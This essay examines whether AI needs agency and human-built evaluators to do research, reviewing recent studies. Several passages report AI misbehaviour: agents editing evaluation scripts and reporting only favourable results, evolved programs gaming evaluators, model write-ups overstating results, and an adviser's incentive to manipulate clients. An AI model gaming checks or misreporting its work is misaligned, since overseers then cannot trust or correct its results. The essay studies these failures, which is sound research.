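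A poor match could mean that the models had found good directions that people had overlooked. The researchers checked this by asking experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This suggests that most of the unusual ideas were weak, although reviewers might undervalue the same things as authors from their own community.

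Researchers can also train an evaluator on past judgements, much as AlphaFold learned from past measurements. In one test, eleven leading models sorted pitches for management research into four tiers of quality. Their accuracy averaged 31%, against 25% for guessing, while panels of journal editors and board members reached 42% by majority vote. The best model trained on years of publication records reached 59%. So a machine can learn something about quality without a formal test, and a specialised evaluator can beat both general models and experts at predicting a field's verdicts. But those verdicts are a proxy for good research, and an evaluator trained on them will probably be least reliable about a concept that would change the field's standards.

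A narrower approach is to learn one person's taste. *TIGER* (2026) trains reward models on research ideas rated by two researchers with PhDs or by AI models acting as researchers. The table shows how often each reward model correctly predicted which of two ideas a human researcher preferred.

| Source of the training ratings | Predicting researcher 1 | Predicting researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
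| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| Terra (AI) | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 (AI) | 60% | 53% |
| Haiku (AI) | 54% | 46% |

Two people are a tiny sample, but their tastes were evidently similar enough for one person's ratings to help predict the other's. Gemini's and Haiku's ratings were even more alike, and a reward model trained on either one's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 91% of the time. However, the Gemini-trained model barely beat guessing at predicting researcher 2's preferences, and the Haiku-trained model did worse than guessing. A panel of AI judges could therefore agree almost unanimously with each other and still disagree with the people they were supposed to represent.

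The same uniformity appears when models generate ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers were similar. They suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it pushes a model toward answers that most raters find familiar. If so, using models from more companies will add less variety than one might hope.

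### Would stricter checks help?

Adding more checks may not make up for an unreliable one. Stricter screening did not produce better rules in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, the November 2026 experiment on scheduling jobs and sharing computing work among vehicles. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their predictions and method of analysis before collecting the main data.

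For each of 100 comparisons in each domain, a small language model proposed 20 rules and a random generator produced another 20. The researchers then applied three screens of increasing strictness to the same proposals. The weakest did minimal checks, the middle one enforced all the constraints, and the strictest added a stress test. After each screen, they took the surviving rule that did best on the training data and tested it once on fresh data. They predicted that stricter screening would increase the language model's advantage over the random generator.

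In the vehicle problem, the language model's average advantage fell from 0.102 to 0.062 under the strictest screen. In scheduling, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The stress test changed which of the model's rules won in 23 of the 100 vehicle comparisons, but improved the result in only one. In one case, it removed a rule that would have scored 0.524, and the replacement broke a constraint on the fresh data and scored zero. In scheduling, the stress test changed the winner 14 times and improved the result in ten of them.

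The experiment had several weaknesses. The two weaker screens chose the same rule in 199 of 200 comparisons, so the experiment could hardly test the difference between them. In the vehicle domain, the strictest screen rejected only slightly more of the deliberately bad rules than the weakest did. The scheduling comparisons all reused the same 154 orders. The language model had only half a billion parameters, and the best of its 20 rules did worse than the best of 20 random ones about half the time. A stronger model might give the screens better candidates.

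The result is also a poor guide to stricter peer review of research ideas, because a fixed formula scored every rule. But it does show that an added check can do harm by rejecting good candidates, even when the check is exact and works as intended. Reviewers who disagree about what makes an idea good have even more ways to reject good ones.

### Agents with and without a metric

Choosing between proposals is only a small part of research, so some evaluations give an AI agent a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers from the original projects then judged the results and rejected both.

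A companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains what went wrong. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their existing findings and kept pursuing unpromising directions. According to R&D World, one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer again recommended rejection. The other spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. The team reran one experiment with different software around the model, and nearly every failure happened again.

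A missing evaluator can't explain all of this. The agents also ignored a strict limit on the paper's length, which is among the easiest things in research to check. One agent even had a kind of evaluator, an AI reviewer that kept recommending rejection, but a verdict helps only if the agent responds by trying something better.

The research group Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in November, when it tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them poor evaluators of their own research.

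Agents have done much better when researchers gave them a metric. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was AI safety research, like the proposals in TASTE, but somebody had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them.

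*TasteVal* (October 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Yudkowsky counted designing an experiment as planning, and on these tasks AI already does it better than experts. However, the people who set the tasks chose the questions, and choosing questions is closer to what TASTE measures.

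The systems in both groups are agents, so pursuing goals has not by itself removed the need for an evaluator. An agent can work for days toward "a good paper" without being able to tell whether it is making progress.

The projects also differed in length, difficulty and the models used, which may explain some of the contrast. And a metric doesn't guarantee success. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The models could measure their progress and spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method.

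Pass-or-fail tests of whole projects can also hide progress. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a well-known AI safety experiment in which two programs debate which digit a picture shows. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but scores on a checklist of 14 requirements had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so bad that a checklist would have had almost nothing to grade, and the task might have seemed impossible to score automatically. Some research tasks may seem to lack an evaluator today because models still do them so badly. Others, such as choosing which of two safety projects to fund, will be harder to score with a checklist because experts disagree about what it should include.

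## Who builds the evaluator, and whether that is the agentic part of research

People built nearly all of the evaluators behind AI's scientific successes, mostly for other purposes. Crystallographers who sent structures to the Protein Data Bank (PDB) in the 1970s wanted their colleagues to be able to use them. From about 1990, more and more journals required researchers to deposit a structure's coordinates before publishing a paper about it, which made the record nearly complete. None of them were doing this to train neural networks. Physicists developed density functional theory (DFT) in the 1960s, also without AI in mind, and GNoME used it almost sixty years later to score crystals.

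CASP's founders, by contrast, set out to build a test. They had to persuade experimenters to share sequences before publishing the structures, recruit assessors and choose a score. The organisers still have to make the contest harder as methods improve.

Lean began in 2013 as a tool for checking software and mathematics. Since then, volunteers have done much of the work of defining mathematical objects, because Lean can check a theorem about an object only after somebody has defined that object. Georgiev and colleagues met this limit with AlphaEvolve's sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaProof could put the proof for one construction into Lean only because the proof was fairly simple and Lean's library, mathlib, already contained everything it needed. The proof for a four-dimensional version involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by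 hand.

A score function for AlphaEvolve takes far less work than any of these, since it covers a single problem and one person can write it, but someone still has to write it. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* points out that people chose that problem, wrote the evaluator and decided that the result mattered. If AI systems could write evaluators, they would take over a large part of what people now contribute. Whether they would have to plan to do this depends on what writing an evaluator involves.

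### What eleven mathematicians kept changing

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study of AlphaEvolve's users, documents this work in detail. Eleven mathematicians from American and European universities used the system for three months on problems they chose themselves. They set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians, read their messages to the development team and logged every version of their set-ups. They had designed the interface themselves and had no comparison group, so the study is better evidence of how people work with AlphaEvolve than of how much the interface helps them.

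The mathematicians rarely wrote code. They typed a short description of the problem, and an AI assistant drafted the evaluation function, a starting program and code to draw the results. Most treated the draft as disposable. One participant thought it would be easier to correct the assistant's guesses than to work out every detail beforehand. They ran the draft once in a sandbox, looked at the score and the picture, and asked for changes. Then they typically launched a short experiment, stopped it when something looked wrong, and tried a modified version. They committed to a run of several days only after several rounds of this.

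They revised penalties, constraints and partial credit, and sometimes the whole form of the question. For the kissing problem, earlier users inside the company had found that asking for a program that searches for an arrangement of balls within a time limit worked better than asking for the arrangement directly.

A mathematically sound goal often made a bad score because it didn't reward partial progress. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The obvious score is the number of slices, but it stays the same until a program finds a complete solution with one slice fewer, so AlphaEvolve kept trying new ideas with no measure of whether it was getting closer. The participant and a member of the team discussed giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but the participant objected that a solution that cuts 99% of the edges may look nothing like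 one that cuts them all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is the number of slices plus ten times the share of edges missed, and that lower is better. Five slices that miss 2% of the edges then score 5.2 and beat a complete solution with six slices, so the search may settle on near misses that can never be completed. If the penalty is a thousand times the share missed, the same five slices score 25. Complete solutions now win, but the search may abandon a promising near miss too early. The team suggested a fairly high penalty. As another remedy, participants tracked a second number, the best score among solutions that break no rules. No theorem gives the right penalty, so the practical way to find it is to run the search and check the results.

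A second AI agent also compared each set-up the assistant drafted with a list of known ways to cheat, and caught many common ones before the experiment began. Others appeared only during long runs. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". One evolved program defined its own type of list with a different meaning of "length", so an evaluator that checked the list's length got a false result. Because the programs could run to more than a thousand lines, participants usually caught such tricks by looking at the constructions and pictures. They also watched the graph of scores for gains so small that chance or rounding error could explain them.

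Georgiev and colleagues estimate that preparing a problem took a few hours at most on average, which seems hard to reconcile with all this. Their estimate is reasonable for someone experienced at building evaluators who is working on a problem that already has a quantity to optimise, but it is probably too low for anyone else. One of the group, Adam Zsolt Wagner, helped to develop AlphaEvolve and is also an author of the user study, and most of their 67 problems came from the literature with a quantity to maximise or minimise already attached. The estimate also covers the set-up, but not necessarily every later repair. They too call the choice of evaluator critical, and they describe searches that drifted toward trivial solutions until somebody designed a cleverer score.

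Bérczi, one of the early outside users, describes repairing the evaluator for one of his problems. In this problem, a program is given a set of cards, each showing the same network with a different node removed and all the labels gone, and has to rebuild the network. The evaluator scored an answer by making a new set of cards from it and comparing them with the originals. At first it compared short fingerprints of the cards, which was fast. But two different cards can have the same fingerprint, so a program could earn a high score without rebuilding the network correctly. Bérczi switched to exact comparisons, at least for the smaller networks. He also saved networks that earlier programs had failed to rebuild and tested later programs on them. The best program then rebuilt all 896 test networks.

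AI tools helped Bérczi write the evaluation code and summarised runs of more than 5,000 candidates, which made mistakes in the scoring easier to spot. He still considers it the mathematician's job to design evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics.

### SAGA: a system that revises its own objectives

The next step is to let a system revise its own evaluator. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, which designs molecules, materials and industrial processes while changing the scores it uses to judge them.

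One of SAGA's tasks, designing a plant that separates butanol from water, shows why the scores need to change. A system that scored designs only on the purity of the output produced pure butanol, but it also added equipment that did nothing, because the score didn't penalize this. SAGA added scores for capital cost and for the amount of material flowing around the plant. Its designs were cheaper, and their butanol was almost as pure.

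SAGA's inner loop is an ordinary search, much like AlphaEvolve's, and its outer loop runs after each search. In the outer loop, an analyser built on language models writes a report on what is wrong with the candidates. A planner reads the report along with the goal, which people have written in plain language, and proposes new objectives. An implementer then looks for ways to calculate each objective, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to calculate an objective, it prompts the planner to propose another. Then the inner loop starts again.

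In the search for new antibiotics, the first round produced molecules with high predicted activity that would have made poor drugs. The analyser found that predicted activity conflicted with drug-likeness (a standard index of how closely a molecule resembles successful drugs), and that 80% of the high-activity molecules contained primary amines, a chemical group that the body tends to break down quickly. The planner responded by adding a score for metabolic stability, which starts at 1 and subtracts 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each exposed phenol and 0.10 for certain other groups. Experts later judged the score sound, but its numbers are rules of thumb, and nothing in the loop measured how long a molecule would last in the body.

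Du and colleagues compared SAGA with its inner loop running alone on the initial objectives. In the antibiotic task, the inner loop over-optimised predicted activity and produced much less drug-like molecules. In a search for magnets without rare-earth elements, it found strongly magnetic materials that were not stable enough. SAGA's results were better balanced in both tasks.

The antibiotic comparison is less impressive than it looks. The written goal asked for drug-like molecules from the start, but the initial objectives included no score for drug-likeness, so the inner loop alone had no way to satisfy that part of the request. SAGA showed that it could find a requirement stated in plain language that no score covered, and write a score for it. This is a useful ability, and a large part of what the assistant and the mathematicians did together in the user study. The comparison is weaker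 evidence that SAGA can discover a requirement nobody had thought of, although metabolic stability, which the instructions didn't mention by name, may count as a modest example.

Most of the benefit also came early, and objectives added after the first revision did not clearly improve the molecules. Results were similar whether scientists approved each set of objectives, commented only on the analysis, or left SAGA to run alone. SAGA could therefore revise the objectives without help, but this task required little revision.

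As a check from outside the loop, the team had 28 molecules made and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four stopped more than 80% of its growth when combined with a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to get through. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at the dose it needed. That molecule is chemically unlike known antibiotics, but it needed a high dose, and Du and colleagues say it needs to become more potent and better at entering bacteria.

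In a separate task, SAGA designed nanobodies, small antibodies of a type found in camels and llamas, to bind a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of the 24 that the team tested did bind. SAGA's combined score ranked these three significantly higher than the rest, while none of the individual scores did. With only three successes, however, much of the combined score's advantage could be due to luck.

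The team tested only SAGA's candidates in the laboratory, so the results can't show whether changing the objectives led to more successes than fixed objectives would have. People were also more involved than the phrase "designed by SAGA" suggests. The researchers looked for molecules similar to SAGA's designs that two suppliers could provide, rescored them, and had an expert choose which to test. Some of the original designs came from runs in which scientists had reviewed every set of objectives.

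People had supplied much of the evaluator too. For the antibiotics, they wrote the goal and five initial scores, including a predictor of activity trained on their own laboratory data, and chemists set the thresholds a candidate had to pass. For the nanobodies, they chose the target and which part of it to bind, took the basic framework from an existing drug, provided eleven initial scores, and named eight that SAGA always had to keep. SAGA extended an evaluator that already worked fairly well, and it could add only scores that a computer can calculate.

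### Other systems that write scores, tests and tasks

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) tried to make a system's scores harder to exploit by using many at once. Their agents designed programs for solving 3-SAT puzzles. A computer can quickly check whether a program has solved one puzzle, but it is much harder to tell whether a program that is fast on small puzzles will stay fast on large ones, and testing it on large ones takes a lot of computation. The agents wrote 414 programs and accumulated 42 ways of scoring them.

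Each score ranks all the programs, and the system combines the rankings by a weighted vote. The weight of score $i$ is proportional to

$$\max(\tilde\tau_i,0)\times 0.9^{\,a_i},$$

where $\tilde\tau_i$ is the median correlation between its ranking and those of the other scores, and $a_i$ is its age in rounds. A five-round-old score with a median correlation of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.35, slightly less than a new score with a correlation of 0.4. A score that tends to disagree with the others gets no vote. Another agent reviews the scores from time to time and can raise or lower their weights.

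The best program from this search needed less than 1/38 as many steps as a carefully tuned standard method on puzzles with 2,560 variables. Zhang and colleagues then ran the search with different kinds of scoring. The table gives the largest puzzle size at which a program solved more than half of the test puzzles. That size was 453 at the start of every run.

| Scoring | After 56 new programs | At the end |
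|---|---|---|
| Changing set of scores | 905 | 1,280 |
| Changing set, without the reviewing agent | 905 | 905 |
| Fixed expert score, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert score, second run | 640 | 640 |
| Fixed score written by a language model | 905 | 905 |
| Other fixed scores (three runs) | 453 | 453 |

The last two rows come from shorter runs, with about 60 new programs instead of 166. One of the two runs with a fixed expert score did best of all and produced the fastest program, which counts against the idea that scores have to change during research. But the other did poorly, so the good result may have depended on luck. The expert score also had a weakness. It ranked one program second even though nobody had tested it on puzzles with more than 320 variables, because a curve fitted to its times on small puzzles predicted good results on large ones. The combined vote ranked that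 program 172nd.

Some systems produce tests in bulk. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a method for turning published papers into scored research tasks. An agent must first reproduce a paper's result and then try to improve on it, and its score is the improvement over the reproduced result. This avoids rewarding an agent for beating a published number that was wrong. Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, helped build DiscoBench, which generates more than 400 million AI research tasks from a much smaller set of parts. In both cases, the standard of success comes from earlier human work, such as a paper's own measure or a familiar benchmark, and the software turns it into tasks on which an agent can practise.

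*EurekAgent* (2026) lets agents decide how to work and focuses on designing the environment they work in. But it is meant for discoveries with verifiable objectives, so somebody still has to state the objective.

According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a report of a talk by Raileanu, searching is the easy part, but the right signal to guide it is missing. She would like to reward ideas for novelty or interest as well as performance, but there is no good measure of novelty or interest. Her stopgap is to let a language model judge what a person would find interesting. Such a judge is quick to set up, but at best it reproduces people's opinions about which ideas are promising, and those opinions are not very reliable.

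### Does the work require an agent?

The mathematicians in the user study clearly met the definition of agentic. They considered both what the score meant and how a search would respond to it. They set a penalty by predicting that response, and launched short experiments mainly to find out whether the score worked. They also kept the purpose of the result in mind. In another of his problems, Bérczi was looking for a rule that transforms one number grid into another. He added a bonus for rules that change only a few cells because a mathematician could more easily turn such a rule into a proof, which the original score did not take into account.

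A job may not require planning even if people plan when they do it. Structural biologists plan for months to determine the shape of one protein, but AlphaFold can often predict it in minutes without planning. The same could be true of building evaluators.

Most of evaluator building could be divided into small, well-defined tasks, with one model to draft a score, another to look for loopholes, a third to describe what went wrong in a test run, and so on. The language model that translated ordinary problems into formal statements for AlphaProof's training already worked this way, doing each translation in a single step. The checker that looks for known loopholes in AlphaEvolve set-ups is called an agent, but its task is also small and well defined.

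SAGA roughly combines such pieces. Over several rounds, it chooses objectives for their expected effect on the next batch of candidates, then uses the results to choose again. The system as a whole therefore fits the definition of agentic, even if no single call to a language model does. But it is only slightly agentic, which suggests that this work may need little agency. Its designers fixed the order of the steps, its code runs in isolated containers, and its main decisions are which objectives to use next and when to stop.

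Another objection is that communities can build excellent evaluators without anyone planning them, as the history of the PDB suggests. Thousands of laboratories pursued their own questions, and their combined results happened to be an almost ideal training set. But each structure came from a project that people had to plan, in which they grew crystals, repeated failed experiments and applied for time on X-ray machines. The PDB shows that nobody has to intend to build an evaluator, but it doesn't show whether systems that can't plan could have produced the measurements.

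A more serious objection is that prediction might replace the trial and error. A model that had seen enough score functions, and how searches exploited them, might write a sound one at the first attempt, as an experienced programmer avoids common bugs without testing for each. There is some support for this. The expert score that led to the fastest 3-SAT program was never revised during the search, and the loophole checker succeeded by working from a list of past mistakes. But new exploits kept appearing after the checker had approved a set-up, and the expert score failed in its second run. Such prediction is likely to be weakest in a new field, where there are few past mistakes to learn from.

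Some trial runs will therefore be necessary, but a system can run them without much planning. A simple formula can choose the next chemical reaction to test, and a fixed routine could try a scoring function, search against it for an hour, report anything suspicious and try again. The difficult step is recognising that a high score is wrong, which the mathematicians did by looking at a picture and seeing that it wasn't what they wanted. This takes knowledge and judgement, but a model could make the judgement in one step.

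For scores that a computer can calculate, the evidence suggests that building an evaluator requires a modest amount of agency, spread over short loops in a sandbox, and that better prediction could reduce it further. Evaluators that rest on new measurements require more. Somebody has to run the instruments, and in CASP's case somebody had to persuade rival laboratories to share unpublished work. Those tasks involve long sequences of actions in the world, with obstacles that nobody can list in advance. SAGA did none of them, and Du and colleagues say that when computers can't validate a result, SAGA would need feedback from human experts or an automated laboratory.

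### What evaluates the evaluator

A system that improves its own scoring needs another evaluator to tell better scoring from worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one could define a higher objective and use it to improve the lower ones, but that this only moves the difficulty, including the risk of gaming, up one level.

The researchers used many imperfect scores to check one another. This works when the scores have different faults. If most share a fault, they agree, gain weight and outweigh the one that is right. All 42 scores came from a single research programme, and the agents all ran on the same language model, so shared faults are a real possibility. In the end, the researchers compared the different kinds of scoring by a measure they had chosen themselves, the largest puzzle size a program could handle.

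In practice, every chain of evaluators ends somewhere. Lean's ends with a kernel small enough for experts to inspect and a person who confirms that the formal statement means what it should. The chain for SAGA's antibiotic scores ends, for now, with a lab test of whether bacteria grow on a plate. That test is also a proxy, but its result doesn't depend on SAGA's software being correct.

The evaluators higher up the chain can be slow and expensive because they are used much less often. In the nanobody task, SAGA used about 12,000 predicted structures, three rounds of objectives and 24 laboratory tests. Less frequent use also protects an evaluator from over-optimisation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12,000 candidates scores on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three only 0.85. Choosing among only three sets of objectives would therefore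 limit the harm a flawed standard could do. That protection would disappear if a system tried thousands of sets of objectives and kept whichever looked best.

The regress means that the aim has to come from outside the scores. In SAGA it came from a sentence or two of plain English. Writing such a sentence takes a person who wants something, but hardly any planning. The regress doesn't rule out automated evaluator building or show that the builder must be an agent.

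AlphaEvolve can exploit mistakes in its fixed evaluation function but can't edit it, so any change to it is a person's decision. A system that rewrites its own scores lacks this protection, and a rewrite that makes the score more accurate may look much like one that makes it easier to satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents fewer restrictions in preliminary experiments, some drifted from the goal, cheated by modifying the evaluation scripts or reported only favourable results. The researchers went back to fixed roles and limits on what each agent could change. SAGA's safeguard is the written goal, which its planner and analyser read in every round. But when SAGA runs alone, language models also interpret the goal, and any misreading becomes part of the score.

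## What dependence on evaluators shows about planning

Someone who thinks that highly capable AI must plan can answer the examples of AlphaFold, FunSearch and GNoME with the following argument.

1. The celebrated results from non-agentic systems came in areas where people had already supplied a cheap and reliable evaluator.
2. Much important research has no such evaluator.
3. Supplying an evaluator, or making progress without one, takes planning.
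4. So these results don't show that AI could do such research without planning.

The argument removes a piece of evidence against MIRI's view but adds none in its favour. Even if every step holds, the broadest version of that view, that all highly capable thinking is planning toward outcomes in the world, is still false. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any person could by thinking about them, and it doesn't plan. The argument can protect only a narrower claim, about research that nobody can score easily. Yudkowsky was close to this position in 2021, since he accepted that a superhuman theorem prover might not need to be an agent.

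### How much the famous results owed to their evaluators

The first step depends on what counts as an evaluator. The term should not cover all training data, even though AlphaFold learned from measured structures. If it did, every language model would have an evaluator, because its training text is used to score its guesses about each next word. The first step would then be true of anything that learns from data, and the second would be false, since people have written about almost every research question, including those that nobody can test.

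The solution is to ask what the score measures. A structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a measurement of what AlphaFold predicts. A paper in a language model's training text only shows what scientists write, which may be neither true nor important. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares AI research systems and also examines whether each system's evaluator is independent, reliable and grounded in the world. A model that grades its own proofs, for example, is not an independent evaluator.

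By these standards, AlphaFold, AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaProof all had real evaluators, and GNoME had a weaker one because its energies came from a simulation. The models that later wrote olympiad proofs in plain English had no outside evaluator while they worked. But they reason at length before they answer, and their makers have published too little to show how much of that reasoning is planning. So they are evidence that AI can sometimes succeed without an outside evaluator, but not clear evidence that non-agentic AI can.

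Li also warns of "claim drift", or sliding from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one. There is good evidence that AlphaFold predicted structures without planning, but its accuracy is not enough to establish the much stronger claim that AI can do biology without planning.

The record of successes is also biased, because a result from AI becomes famous only if somebody can confirm it, and an evaluator makes that much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-agentic systems solved equally many problems with and without an evaluator, and that people could confirm 90% of the solutions found with an evaluator but only 5% of those found without one. About 95% of the confirmed solutions would have had an evaluator. If we looked at six famous systems, there would be a 72% chance that all six had one, even though evaluators made no difference to success. If evaluators were essential,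 that chance would be 100%, which is only about 1.4 times as high.

Researchers' choice of problems may strengthen this bias. Bisht and colleagues blame that choice on the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring whatever is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as others. The study also linked AI adoption to a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. Bisht and colleagues think AI draws researchers toward questions with plenty of data. If they are right, few people have seriously tried non-agentic systems on other questions, so the lack of famous successes there is weak evidence that such systems can't succeed.

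Selection explains why somebody could confirm FunSearch's record cap set, but it doesn't explain why FunSearch scored about a million programs while searching for it. FunSearch needed those scores to choose which programs to build on. AlphaFold would have had almost nothing to learn from without measured structures. How these systems work is therefore much better evidence that they depended on evaluators than a count of how many had them. It doesn't show whether a different non-agentic design could have succeeded without an evaluator.

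An evaluator is not enough by itself, either. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the two factors of 8,051 takes longer, and the difference grows rapidly with the size of the number. Encryption often relies on 617-digit numbers, each the product of two large primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but there are about $10^{305}$ primes of the right size to try, and the check doesn't show how close a wrong guess is. No published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a practical time.

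AlphaFold 2's competitors in the 2020 protein structure prediction contest had access to the same public archive, but the next best method's median error was nearly three times as large. The archive made AlphaFold 2's success possible, and the design of the network accounts for much of the rest. The success therefore can't be credited to the evaluator alone.

### Leaving the planning to people

The second step is easier to defend, but a single project often includes both research with an evaluator and research without one. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which could make batteries safer and more powerful. A system called MatterGen can propose materials to fit whatever property a scientist specifies. A simulation can estimate some of these properties in hours, while making and testing a material can take months. But somebody must also decide, without a calculation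 to settle it, whether the field is currently held back most by how well the material conducts ions, how stable it is where it touches other parts of the battery, or how easily a factory could make it.

A non-agentic system can therefore do part of such a project while people do the rest. This is a gap in the third step, which doesn't specify who has to do the planning. Crystallographers planned the experiments that filled the PDB, and AlphaFold used the resulting data without doing any planning.

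In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases his account of advanced AI on this division of labour. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together could do any task people want, including developing new services. Some of the services would be agents, but he sees agents as "useful products, not necessary components" of the process that develops AI.

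Drexler's example of engineering design resembles AlphaEvolve. One component turns a person's request into a formal specification, and others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. No component is assigned to bring about a future state of the world. He expects people's work to shift toward "general task description and performance evaluation", which means people would still supply the evaluators.

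Drexler applies the same idea to cancer research. He finds it hard to imagine developers handing over all of it as one task. The work includes modelling cells, running experiments, dividing up money, treating patients and regulating treatments. Different AI systems could help different people with each part, and no single system would need "cure cancer" as its goal. This addresses a common worry in AI safety that a superintelligent system with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments.

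The choice of score also affects whether an AI adviser has an incentive to manipulate its client. Suppose the adviser can recommend plan A, which would work 90% of the time if the client followed it, or plan B, which would work 60% of the time. The client has a 30% chance of following plan A and a 90% chance of following plan B. If developers train the adviser to maximise actual success, it will recommend B, which succeeds 54% of the time overall, against 27% for A. It can raise its score further by manipulating the client. If developers score each plan by how well it would work when followed, A scores higher, and persuading the client does not improve the adviser's score. Drexler concludes that an AI can give excellent advice without any incentive to steer the people it advises.

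This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the first three steps that the AI itself must plan, because people and institutions can do any planning that research needs. It is a weaker answer to MIRI, whose claim is about an AI that carries out long projects by itself. Drexler also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that interactions among services could accidentally produce agent-like behaviour, and that somebody will probably build general-purpose agents unless others prevent it.

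### Branwen's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that people would keep the planning for themselves. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will outcompete "tool AIs", which only answer questions and leave all action to people.

Part of his case is economic. If human approval takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The faster the AI becomes, the more its users gain by removing that step. This applies to research as much as to trading or driving, though many experiments would remain slow even without human approval.

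Branwen's more original argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature above which a reaction works, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand trials, but testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take only ten.

Sometimes a passive system can't learn the task at all. Branwen imagines training a robot arm to grip objects using a record of random movements. Gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements, so the record would probably contain no successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best idea, sees what happens and adjusts can gradually learn to grip. This example is the best support for the third step of the argument, because the necessary data don't exist until an agent acts.

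Branwen also argues that an agent can never be worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever action helps. But this argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and it doesn't show that the tool would fail at any particular piece of research. Branwen also acknowledges that agents can take much more computing to train and that reinforcement learning, the usual way of training them, is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

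Branwen's idea of agency is also very broad. He includes a network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on next. These choices improve AI systems, but most have no effect outside the computer. The rule of halving a temperature range is agentic in his sense, even though it fits in one line and has no goal beyond finding the answer.

One of his main examples, AlphaGo, has the same limitation. DeepMind first trained the program to predict human players' moves, then had it play against itself, which raised it from professional to superhuman level. Acting clearly helped it learn, but its actions were moves in a simulated game whose rules decide every winner without error. Because AlphaGo had both agency and a perfect evaluator, it can't show what agency achieves without an evaluator.

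Branwen's argument is therefore more convincing about what people will build than about what research requires. A laboratory might well prefer an agent that runs its own experiments to a tool that needs instructions, even if the tool would eventually produce the same result.

### Scientist AI: probability in place of a score

The Scientist AI proposal aims to keep one of the main benefits Branwen describes, the choice of informative experiments, without building an agent. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data, and the other works out what those theories imply about any question. A theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data, and it halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, given data $D$, is a weighted average over all theories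 $T$:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(y\mid x,T).$$

Suppose that only two theories fit the data, both equally well, and that one is three bits shorter and so gets eight times the weight. If the shorter theory implies a 90% chance that a drug works and the longer one implies 10%, the weighted average is 81%. The system takes a candidate hypothesis and returns a probability, so it is itself an evaluator, learned from data.

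The same probabilities can be used to rank experiments by their expected information. An experiment's expected information is the uncertainty about its result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right theory were known. In the example, one trial of the drug would yield about 0.23 bits. If both theories instead gave a 50% chance of success, the result would be more uncertain, but the trial would yield no information because neither outcome would favour one theory over the other.

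Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to propose informative experiments for people to carry out. This answers Yudkowsky's point about experiment design, because the system only ranks experiments by a fixed score, keeps no memory between questions and can't run the experiments itself.

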